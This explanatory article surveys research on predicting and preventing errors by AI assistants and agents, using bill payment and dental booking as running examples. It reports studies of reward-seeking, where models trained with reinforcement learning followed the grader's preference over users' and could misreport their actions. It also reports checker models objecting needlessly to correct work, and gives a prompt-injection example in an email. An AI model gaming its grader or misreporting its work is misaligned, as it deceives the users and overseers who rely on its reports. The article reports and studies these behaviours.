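People tend to judge an assistant as they would a new colleague, from the few things they have seen it do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people do this. Survey participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw the model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

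For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the second question did not change people's estimate. When people did revise their estimate, they could be badly wrong. For example, participants who saw a correct answer to an economics calculation became more confident that the same model could do a line of plain arithmetic, but Llama-2 70B got the arithmetic wrong after getting the economics right.

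A more capable model can therefore be harder to use well. In one of the researchers' examples, a model can do only arithmetic, and its users soon learn to give it nothing else. A second model can also do advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. The second model is more capable, but a user who has seen it do advanced calculus will also give it elementary problems, which it will get wrong.

To see whether this happened with real models, Vafa and colleagues trained a small model to imitate the participants' revisions and compared its predictions with the answers of eight language models. Of the eight, GPT-4 fitted the predictions best when right and wrong answers mattered equally, but worst when a user would delegate only if 99% sure. The scores in the second case were close, at 0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the best model.

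Other early experiments found similar assumptions. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes work by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people assumed that a model would struggle with the same tasks as a person.

Users cannot safely assume that models fail only at tasks people find hard. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 on tasks that included additions, anagrams, questions about cities and science, and reformatting information. Accuracy fell as the questions became harder for people, but the models also failed at some of the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly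 at medium and high difficulty. Newer models also gave plausible wrong answers where older ones had given no usable answer.

### Are newer models easier to judge?

All of those models are now obsolete, and mistakes on easy tasks have become much rarer. In July 2025, *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, from Google DeepMind, still found leading reasoning models failing at simple counting, logic and travel planning. By November 2026, the five best models each answered at least 96% of Humanity's First Exam correctly.

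The remaining errors still come with little warning. Kelly and colleagues found that the models on that exam declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of their wrong responses. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they got wrong, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. But the researchers did not count how often the models hedged when they were right, so it is unclear whether a hedged answer is more likely to be wrong.

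Recent evidence conflicts on whether models and people find the same things hard. On Humanity's First Exam, models did worst on the kinds of question that people did best on. But *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 between human and model accuracy on 160 problems about finding the most likely explanation. People were right 85% of the time on problems that at least three-quarters of the models solved, and 49% on problems that at least three-quarters failed.

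Both results could hold if difficulty for people helps predict an assistant's mistakes within one kind of task but not between kinds. The 2024 results also fit this, since accuracy fell with difficulty within each type of question. A user could then expect an assistant to make more mistakes on a confusing four-page bill than on a one-page bill. But if the user found it easier to book a dental appointment than to deal with either bill, they could not infer much from that about how well the assistant would book one.

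Users can also learn a model's weak points if there are only a few. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) sorted school mathematics problems by the skill they required, then looked for skills at which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. They found five for GPT-3.5, which accounted for 38% of its errors, and only one for the stronger GPT-4o, which accounted for 11%. Teaching people such patterns helped them anticipate a model's errors, but knowing GPT-4o's one pattern would not have warned them of most of its mistakes.

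### Well calibrated but no help

The model's own estimate of its chance of success might give a better warning. Researchers judge such estimates by several measures, and an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

Suppose two agents each pay the same ten bills, and each gets seven right and three wrong. Agent A states 70% confidence every time. Agent B states 99% on the seven it gets right and 89% on the three it gets wrong.

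To calculate calibration error, a tester groups the tasks by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (n_g / N) × |confidence_g − success rate_g|

Here n_g is the number of tasks in group g and N is the total. All of agent A's bills fall into one group, where its confidence and success rate are both 70%, so its calibration error is 0. Agent B's is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.89, or about 0.27.

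The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. The Princeton researchers subtract it from 1, which makes higher better. On the standard scale, agent A scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21, and agent B scores 0.24.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). As used in the Princeton study, it is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The ten bills form 21 such pairs. Agent A's confidence is tied in all of them, so it scores 0.5, while agent B's is always higher for the success, so it scores 1.

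| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the seven successes | 70% | 99% |
| Confidence on the three failures | 70% | 89% |
| Calibration error (best is 0) | 0 | 0.27 |
| Brier score (best is 0) | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| AUROC (best is 1) | 0.5 | 1 |

Agent A has better calibration and a better Brier score than agent B, but its user can't tell which bills to check. Agent B is far too confident, but a developer who noticed the pattern could make it stop whenever its confidence fell below 95%, which would have prevented all three errors. Software can also correct overconfidence like agent B's by replacing each stated figure with the success rate that usually goes with it. Neither method would help agent A, because it gives the same figure for every bill.

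### Asking the agent

Real agents often combine the faults of both. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models of late 2025 on 100 difficult programming tasks. For each task, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished code. The second agent could read files but not run tests.

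| Model | Actual success | Estimate after seeing the code | AUROC before the work | AUROC after seeing the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished code did not improve the forecasts and may have made them worse, though with only 100 tasks the differences could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that finished work looks plausible and so reassures the reviewer. In one failed attempt, an ordinary reviewer saw a small, sensible-looking change and gave it an 85% chance of success. A reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that a later step would discard the new information, and gave it 25%.

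Telling reviewers to look for bugs generally reduced overconfidence, but with GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered confidence by about the same amount on good and bad work. A standard statistical correction improved calibration far more, cutting that model's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But such a correction normally doesn't change how tasks rank by confidence, so the AUROC would stay at about 0.58. The result would be much like agent A, whose confidence is accurate on average but gives little indication of which tasks will fail. The Princeton researchers saw a milder version of this on GAIA.

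Doubts that appeared during the work did little to predict failure either. Confidence fell over the course of 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the opposite trend in Claude Sonnet models, which grew more confident as they worked through 499 programming tasks. Those models rated their own progress after every tool call, whereas Kaddour and colleagues used a separate agent as the observer, which may explain the difference. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete, but it also rose, more slowly, on tasks they would fail. Most of the OpenAI models became slightly better at telling the two apart. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

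Work from later in 2026 is a little more encouraging. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tried three ways of asking agents for their confidence. All three gave figures that were too high but still useful for ranking. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) also found that agents overestimated their scores on average, though less when they had more information.

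People who know the subject can sometimes predict a model's failures better than the model can. In *SciPredict* (2026), models tried to predict the results of scientific experiments, and both the models and human experts rated how difficult each question was. The experts' ratings tracked the models' accuracy more closely than the models' own ratings did.

A model's internal calculations may also predict its failures better than its stated confidence does. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers that read the numbers inside a model before it begins its answer. The probes predicted failures better than the problems' difficulty for people did. The length of a model's reasoning was a poor predictor, because one model wrote more on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them easily. Using a probe requires access to the model's internals, which a company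 that rents the model usually doesn't have.

### Forecasts from outside

An outside predictor learns from a record of which tasks the model completed, without needing the model's opinion or access to its internals. The simplest version forecasts the model's average accuracy for every task, so, like agent A, it has an AUROC of 0.5.

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) describes each test question by what it demands. The researchers defined 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and how unusual the question is, with levels from 0 to 5 and above. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions on every scale. The same scales describe the models being tested. A model with an ability of 4 in logical reasoning should solve about half of the questions at level 4.

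These profiles can explain why a model does well on one test and badly on another that supposedly measures the same ability. One small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on a set of school mathematics problems but 13.3% on a set of olympiad problems. Its quantitative reasoning ability was 4.5, while a typical school problem required level 2 and the olympiad problems required levels around 4 or 5 on several scales.

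The researchers then trained a program to predict success from the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. Across 15 models, its average AUROC was 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on benchmarks it had never seen. A score of 0.75 means that, given one question the model will answer correctly and one it will get wrong, the program gives the second a better chance of success a quarter of the time. The test used text questions and did not cover agents. The most accurate of the 15 models was OpenAI's o1, from 2024.

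Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, applied a related method to agents that write software. They adapted a formula from school and university testing:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(m + s − d))

Here m is the model's ability, s is the scaffold's contribution and d is the task's difficulty. The researchers estimated m and s from published results. For a new task, they estimated d from its features, such as how much specialist knowledge it needs and how easily someone could verify the result.

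The best version's AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.84 on new tasks from four familiar benchmarks. On two unfamiliar benchmarks, different versions scored from 0.67 to 0.74. These figures are higher than those for self-assessment, but they overstate what a user could expect, because the tests mixed strong and weak agents and a predictor can score well partly by telling them apart. Predicting from each agent's average alone gave an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.73 on new tasks.

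The predictor was also given the correct solution and the tests that would grade the agent's work, which nobody has for a new task. With only the problem description, its AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.79, and on one benchmark this was no better than using the averages. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) reports a higher AUROC of 0.937, but that figure measures how well a similar formula fits the results it was built from.

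### Acting only when success is likely

An assistant can use even an imperfect forecast of failure to decline the tasks that seem riskiest. Researchers use the term "coverage" for the share of tasks it still attempts. Lowering coverage should reduce the error rate on the remaining tasks, by an amount that depends on how well the forecast separates failures from successes (its "discrimination").

Suppose an assistant would get 10% of bills wrong, and its confidence scores for successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.75, declining the fifth of the bills it is least confident about would reduce the error rate on the rest to 6.3%. With an AUROC of 0.62, the highest GPT-5.2-Codex achieved with forecasts made before starting work, the rate would be 8.5%. Reducing the rate to 1% with an AUROC of 0.75 would require declining about 96% of the bills. The 96%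 figure depends heavily on the shape of the curves, but forecasts of this quality can't turn a 90% reliable assistant into a 99% reliable one without giving most of the work back to the user.

The best threshold depends on how much worse a wrong action is than no action. To stop benchmarks from rewarding guesses, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the threshold, t, and scoring it accordingly. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

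p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 9 points at 90%, and 99 points at 99%. Most current benchmarks in effect set t to 0. Vafa and colleagues used the same relation in reverse to work out how sure a cautious user would need to be before delegating.

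The rule also works with money. If a correct payment saves the user $2 worth of time and a wrong one causes $98 worth of trouble, the ratio is 49, and the assistant should pay only when its chance of success is above 98%. Asking the user first takes some of their time, which lowers the threshold a little.

How well a threshold works depends on how accurately the assistant estimates its probability of success. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each of which earned $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, so a model should have accepted only those it had more than a 50% chance of completing. They chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half. A model that accepted all of them would earn nothing on average, and one with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

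The models' choices were roughly rational given their stated chances of success, but those estimates were too high. GPT-4.1 made almost no profit even when shown its earlier failures. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned considerably more by the ninth contract, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. They became only slightly better at telling good contracts from bad ones.

### A guarantee that depends on familiar cases

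Conformal prediction is a statistical method that produces a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It works even when the model's confidence is not calibrated.

To use this method for bills, a developer could collect 99 past bills, look up the correct amount for each, and score each correct amount by how unlikely it was according to the model. The 95th-lowest score becomes the cut-off. For a new bill, the assistant scores each possible amount and keeps those at or below the cut-off. If only $84.20 remains, the assistant can pay it. If $168.40 also remains, because the statement also prints last month's balance, the assistant can ask the user which amount is right.

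In general, with n past cases and an allowed error rate of α, the cut-off is the score in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The reasoning behind the guarantee is short. If the new bill is like the old ones, the score of its correct amount is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among them. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of falling in the first 95. This holds even for a poor model, which simply produces larger sets. A 99.9% guarantee requires at least 999 past bills, because with fewer the calculation gives no usable cut-off.

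The guarantee applies only to the average over all bills. If one bill in ten were confusing, the sets could contain the correct amount for 99% of plain bills and only 60% of confusing ones, and the average would still be 95%. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the bills that the assistant pays without asking, which are those whose set contains a single amount. If half of the sets contained several amounts, always including the correct one, the single-amount sets could be wrong 10% of the time without breaking the 95% promise.

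The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases was equally likely. This condition fails if a utility redesigns its bill or the developer replaces the model, and it can fail if users start delegating harder errands after a few successes. The calculation doesn't detect these changes, so the developer has to keep checking the results against new bills.

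### From single answers to whole errands

These methods are harder to apply to a chain of actions. If a developer guarantees each of ten steps at 95%, the guarantee for the whole task could be as low as 50%, because the ten 5% risks may add up. To guarantee 95% overall, the developer would have to guarantee each step at 99.5%, and the assistant would stop to ask more often. The steps also depend on one another, so an agent that has saved the wrong account number will then see records unlike those in the developer's past cases.

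The alternative is to treat the whole errand as a single case, but then the timing of the forecast matters. At the start, the agent does not know that the utility's website will ask for a code from the user's phone. Just before the payment, it would know the most it can while a mistake is still preventable, before the money is gone. The closest test of this idea is the reviews of finished code by Kaddour and colleagues, which separated good work from bad only slightly better than chance.

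A correct warning also has to change what the agent does next. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 97 industrial data analysis tasks in which some results should make an agent stop or change course. For example, if too much of the variation in a gauge's readings comes from the gauge itself, further analysis of them is worthless. The researchers paired situations at the same point in a task, one where the data allowed the agent to continue and one where they did not.

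The models made the right choice in 92% of the cases where they should have continued, but in only 19% of the cases where they should have stopped or changed course. They often chose wrongly after finding the problem. In 272 of the cases where they should have stopped or changed course, the agent reported a warning figure that the researchers verified, but it still took the wrong route in 201 of them. An assistant with the same fault might note that a bill shows two balances and then pay one of them anyway.

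The 19% partly reflects strict scoring, which counted running a forbidden analysis as an error even if the agent left the result out of its report. Experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that 47% relied on invalid evidence, with a range of 31% to 61%.

Peng and colleagues also tried telling the models that stopping was an acceptable way to finish. One model then stopped or changed course in 79% of the cases where it should have, up from 23%, but it also began to stop when it should have continued, and its accuracy in those cases fell from 82% to 67%. Claude Fable 5.1 improved from 17% to 44% and continued correctly as often as before. The other 11 models also stayed below 50%.

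## Can training and cross-checking make the model itself more dependable?

Because failures are still hard to predict, developers also try to make the model fail less often. They can train it further, or combine the results of several attempts or several models.

### Rewarding results that a program can check

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives a reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the most. Simulated shops and airlines suit this method because a program can score every attempt, awarding 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A widely used version, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model attempt each task several times and scores each attempt against the others:

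Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i. Training makes the tokens in an attempt more probable if A is positive and less probable if it is negative. If a model books the right dental appointment in three of eight attempts, A is 1.29 for each success and −0.77 for each failure. If all eight fail, A is zero for every attempt and the model learns nothing from the task.

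*Rollout-Time Intervention* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested GRPO on a small model, Qwen3-8B. The model's average success rate rose from 46% to 68% on shop tasks and from 31% to 46.5% on airline tasks, but stayed at 36.8% on telephone support tasks, where the agent has to talk a customer through steps on the customer's own device. The model tended to call the customer's tools itself repeatedly, so GRPO often had no successful attempt to reinforce.

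The researchers' remedy applies when every attempt at a task fails. Copies of the model that can see the scoring criteria find the step that went wrong and rewrite it, and another copy rejects any correction that relies on information the agent could not have had. Training on the corrected attempts raised success on the support tasks to 61.4%. The share of tasks passed in all four runs was 31.6%, compared with 10.5% under GRPO. Without the rejection step, almost all the gain on support tasks disappeared, and the model did worse on a set of navigation tasks than with plain GRPO.

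A newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, had less room to improve on shop tasks, and GRPO raised its success rate only from 82.5% to 84.2%. On 20 hard tasks from another benchmark, its scores under GRPO improved briefly and then collapsed. It reached 85% when trained with corrected attempts, although Chen and colleagues had created training data specifically for those tasks.

### Learning from critiques

A single reward for a 30-step task doesn't show which step caused a failure. In *CAST*, Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead gave models feedback on every action. They had a mid-sized model attempt each of 500 shop tasks five times. Larger models with access to the correct solution, where one was available, then labeled each action as valid or faulty and explained why. The faults were unsupported assumptions, broken shop rules and wrong tools.

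The researchers used these labels to train a small critic that judges an action based only on what the agent knows at that moment. The critic then checked the mid-sized model's actions during new attempts. The researchers trained small agents to imitate the attempts that succeeded, including the critic's comments. For comparison, they trained other agents on successful attempts without the comments.

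| Model and training | Shop, single run | Shop, all four runs | Airline, single run | Airline, all four runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 7.2% | 6.1% | 32.5% | 24.0% |
| 4B, successes only | 27.6% | 12.2% | 13.5% | 8.0% |
| 4B, with critiques | 26.1% | 16.5% | 19.0% | 12.0% |
| 8B, untrained | 14.1% | 5.2% | 13.5% | 8.0% |
| 8B, successes only | 27.6% | 12.2% | 14.0% | 6.0% |
| 8B, with critiques | 30.0% | 14.8% | 9.5% | 6.0% |

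On shop tasks, training with critiques made the agents more consistent than training on successes alone, but barely changed their success rate on single runs. The improvement did not carry over to airline tasks, which were not in the training data, and the 4B model lost about two-fifths of its successes there. These small models still failed most tasks, so the gains may differ in size for leading assistants.

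### Asking, declining and ranking instructions

Developers can discourage guessing by using the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks, which penalizes wrong answers, as a training reward. For an agent, the training tasks should come in pairs. For example, the agent is rewarded for paying an electricity bill when there is only one in the mailbox, and for asking which is right when there are two that conflict. Without the first kind of task, a model could earn the full reward by asking every time.

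The likely result is fewer wrong actions but also fewer successes. GPT-5-mini shows this pattern compared with o4-mini, but the two models differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. Excessive caution is also a risk, as it was when Peng and colleagues told a model it could stop.

Developers also train models to rank instructions by their origin. The developer's standing rules come first and the user's request second, while text from web pages and emails counts only as information. When two instructions conflict, developers reward the response that follows the higher-ranked one. For example, an assistant asked only to find the date of a check-up in a dental practice's email should report the date and ignore a line such as "reply YES to book a whitening session." Too much of this training could make a model ignore useful outside text, such as a notice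 that the practice has moved. Hostile text is a harder test because its author is trying to defeat the ranking.

### Pleasing the grader

The grader, the program or model that assigns rewards during training, should have no place in this ranking. But training rewards a model for whatever the grader accepts, which may differ from what the user wants. A model trained on tasks like those in Thinkingbox, where the final message rarely affects the score, could earn full reward while misreporting what it had done.

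It is hard to detect whether a model has learned to please its grader, because in most tasks the grader and the user want the same thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by training versions of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents that described what its grader preferred and what its users or developers preferred. The versions came from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In an example from the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), users prefer one way of writing a loop in code and the grader prefers another. The researchers avoided stating these preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognize that as a test.

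The models often followed the grader's preference over that of users or developers, and later versions did so more. To check the method, the researchers also tested models deliberately trained to exploit their graders, and these models were much more sensitive to the grader's preference. The o3 versions were unfinished and are now old, so the result can't be used to estimate how often current assistants do this. But it is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can teach this habit. Better graders reduce the problem, for example by scoring the final message as well as the records.

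### Three attempts and a vote

Developers can also leave the model as it is and ask it more than once. Suppose an assistant reads the amount due correctly on 90% of attempts, and the scaffold has it read each bill three times and takes the majority. If the errors are independent, the majority is right when all three readings are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

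The error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. The scaffold must take the vote before it sends any money, because sending the payment three times would be worse than one wrong reading.

Errors are rarely independent, however. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) represents this with a shared failure that affects every attempt at once. Suppose 8% of bills have a layout that the model always misreads. For its overall accuracy to be 90%, it must misread the other bills about 2.2% of the time. Voting almost eliminates those occasional errors but can't correct any of the shared ones:

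error rate after voting = 0.08 + 0.92 × (3 × 0.022² − 2 × 0.022³) ≈ 0.081

The majority is therefore right 91.9% of the time. Voting now adds 1.9 percentage points instead of 7.2, and more attempts could never raise the accuracy above 92%.

Real agents can gain even less. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, a vote over three runs raised the accuracy of four models by 0.1 to 2.0 points. An early wrong step often led an agent to the same wrong answer each time. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed was more useful. For three of the models, 87% to 88% of these answers were correct, compared with 74% to 82% for single runs, but the agents answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. For the fourth, Gemini 3 Pro, requiring agreement made almost no difference.

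Voting also requires a way to tell whether two answers are the same. This is easy for an amount of money but harder for a tool call, which can be written correctly in many ways. *DIANOIA* (2026) found that voting over five attempts added only 0.5 points on a test of tool calls. Voting lowered accuracy on difficult competition mathematics from 70% to 56.7%, because the majority answer is usually wrong on problems that the model usually gets wrong.

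### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using several models makes errors somewhat less alike. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. The errors of two attempts by the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with a still-high 0.59 for two different models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a panel of k models is worth if their errors have an average correlation of φ:

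effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel scored 72.0%, while its best member scored 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel. These questions exaggerate the difficulty somewhat because people disagree about many of the answers. However, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar result in another field. A vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best model alone was 90.5% accurate. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

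Panels can still be worthwhile. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they did better than any single judge. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a vote among different models corrected 36 of the 37 cases in which an individual model failed to list a chemical's hazard codes. The models failed in different ways and on different substances. A developer has to measure how much the models' failures overlap on each task, because this can't be inferred from the number of models.

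The voters also need to work separately. *POIROT* (2026) had groups of agents vote on which of them had caused a failure. When agents in a simulated trading team read one another's self-assessments before voting, they agreed more often, but accuracy fell by 49 points with two of the three models tested.

### A second model as checker

Instead of voting, a second model can inspect each action before the scaffold carries it out. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept the same false claim:

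both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If an assistant and its checker each accept 10% of wrong amounts, both will accept the same wrong amount 1% of the time if their errors are independent, and 3.7% of the time if the correlation is 0.3.

The researchers measured this with 15 models that anyone can download. Judging by their written answers, pairs of models accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time. In tests that read the models' internal calculations, choosing a checker from a different model family lowered the correlation but hardly changed how often both were wrong. A more accurate checker helped more than an unrelated one. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their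 errors, so leading models may overlap further.

A checker can do harm by objecting too often. When Saeidi and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to check the actions of Qwen3-32B, the agent's average success fell from 31.7% to 22.8%. GPT-4.1 objected to about two-thirds of the agent's correct actions, causing needless revisions. The specially trained 8B critic objected to about 15% of correct actions. With that critic, average success was 30.4%, slightly lower than without a checker, but the share of tasks the agent passed in all four runs rose from 11.5% to 19.5%.

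### Saving the effort for difficult requests

Since checks take time and can make good work worse, a developer might reserve them for requests that need them. In *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?*, Chen, Liu and Yu (2026) had a model label each customer's request as simple or complex. Complex requests included those with several changes or a fallback, such as "exchange it if you have the blue one, otherwise refund me." For complex requests, the agent could ask about conflicts, and it reconsidered every change to the records before making it.

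They tested three combinations of models on 114 shop tasks, 61 of which involved conflicts of this kind. A task counted as passed if the agent succeeded in at least three of four runs. On the 61 tasks with conflicts, the number passed rose from 37 to 45 with the first combination, from 48 to 53 with the second and from 41 to 45 with the third. Some of the improvement may be due to chance. In the first combination, only 29 of the 244 runs on these tasks received the extra effort.

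Across all 114 tasks, the second combination's passes fell from 96 to 89. Chen, Liu and Yu suggest that routine requests can dilute the benefit, but dilution can't turn a gain into a loss. On the 53 tasks without conflicts, passes fell from 48 to 36, so the new system apparently failed some tasks that the ordinary agent had passed.

### A million steps without an error

Voting has had its most striking success on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that got 99.9% of moves right would have almost no chance of finishing, because errors accumulate.

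Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, made each move a separate job for GPT-4.1-mini, a small model. Each call received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position. The scaffold kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the right answer wins with probability

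p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

where k is the required lead. At 99.9% accuracy and a lead of three, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, which gives a 99.9% chance of completing the whole puzzle. The system did complete it, without a single error.

Shared errors were a problem even here. Some positions produced far more mistakes than others for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The scaffold discarded answers that were too long or wrongly formatted, because these often came from confused reasoning. Discarding them reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

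The puzzle suited the method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so every position had one correct next move, and the scaffold could compare votes exactly. The model could see everything relevant, and the scaffold could ask it again without changing the state of the puzzle.

A dental booking has few of these advantages. Several appointments may be acceptable, and somebody else may take one between votes. The assistant can't telephone the practice repeatedly to compare answers. If the user forgot to mention a meeting on Thursday, every attempt may choose that same day. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment tested how well a model carries out a plan, and that making the plan is a separate problem. For an errand, voting is most useful on small steps with one right answer, such as reading the date in a confirmation email.

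### When an update breaks an errand

Any of these changes can cause a regression, in which a task that used to work stops working. For example, the small agents that improved at shop tasks got worse at airline tasks. A newer model can also be less consistent than an older one from the same company, as GPT-5.6 Sol was on Thinkingbox.

Developers look for regressions by keeping a set of tasks with known correct results and rerunning them before each update. They need to compare the results task by task, because a better average can hide new failures. If an old model completes 90 of 100 tasks and a new one completes 93, the new one may have succeeded at eight that the old one failed and failed at five that the old one completed. Users who had learned to rely on the assistant for those five tasks would find that it now fails at them.

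Random variation makes the comparison harder. Suppose the old model paid a certain bill correctly in 20 of 20 runs and the new one in 17 of 20. Even if the update had made no difference, three failures among the 40 runs would all fall in the new model's runs about 12% of the time. A developer who tests hundreds of errands this way will see many false alarms and will need more runs to tell which errands the new model really handles worse.

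Once developers confirm a regression, they can delay the update or keep the old model for the affected errands, as long as the provider still offers it. But they can only detect regressions in the errands the test set contains. It may not cover a user's own utility, and the user may not know that the model has changed.

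## How can a bill payment or booking be made safe when the model may err?

Developers can't promise that a model, or next month's update to it, will read every electricity bill correctly, but they can build the scaffold so that most misreadings lead to a refused payment instead of a wrong one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, notes in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that companies deploying agents can use established controls for this. These controls are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same result.

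Such controls reduce wrong payments without making the model more accurate. If a model gets 100 of 10,000 bills wrong and the controls stop 95 of those payments, five wrong payments still go out and 95 bills go back to users. The assistant still completes 99% of the bills, and the rate of wrong payments falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2,000.

### The $84.20 bill, from request to receipt

The model can interpret the request freely while ordinary code restricts what each tool call can do:

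| Step | What the model decides | What ordinary code enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Find the bill | Which words to search for, and which message is the bill | The email tool can search and read, but not send or delete |
| Choose the payee | Which saved payee sent the bill | The payment tool accepts only payees on the user's list |
| Fill in the payment | The amount and the date | Both must agree with the bill |
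| Submit it | Whether to go ahead or ask the user | The amount must be within the user's spending limit |
| Retry after an error | Whether to try again | Every attempt carries the same idempotency key |
| Report the result | How to word it | The status comes from a fresh look at the account |

A model with only read access to email has no tool for replying to the utility or deleting the bill, so it can't do either by mistake. Read access still exposes private messages, so a developer might limit the search to mail from the utility's address.

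The payment tool is typed, meaning each field accepts only one kind of value. The payee field accepts only entries from the user's saved list, so the model can't enter an account number it has invented. The model could still pick the gas company by mistake, because that is on the list too.

The code that checks the payment amount needs a figure that did not come from the model. If the model misreads the email as $842.00 and the code compares the payment with that reading, the two will match and the error will get through. Ideally, the figure comes from the utility's billing system. Otherwise, a simple program can look for the number printed beside "Amount due" and return the bill to the user if it finds none, or more than one.

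A spending limit does not depend on the amount of the current bill. If last year's bills ranged from $61 to $97, the user might set a limit of $120. For a bill of $84.20, that limit would stop a mistaken payment of $842.00 but not one of $48.20, where the model has swapped two digits. Only a comparison with the bill would catch the swapped digits. But if the utility had billed $842.00 by mistake, the payment would match the bill and only the limit would stop it. A tight limit would also send some correct bills back to the user, such as one for $130 after a cold month.

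Separate spending limits for each payee can add up to more than the user expects. The payments company Dakota says in its software documentation that a customer who adds a payee to an agent's list must also have a ceiling on total spending or on the number of payments. Without such a ceiling, an agent with a $120 limit for each of three payees could spend $360.

### Retrying without paying twice

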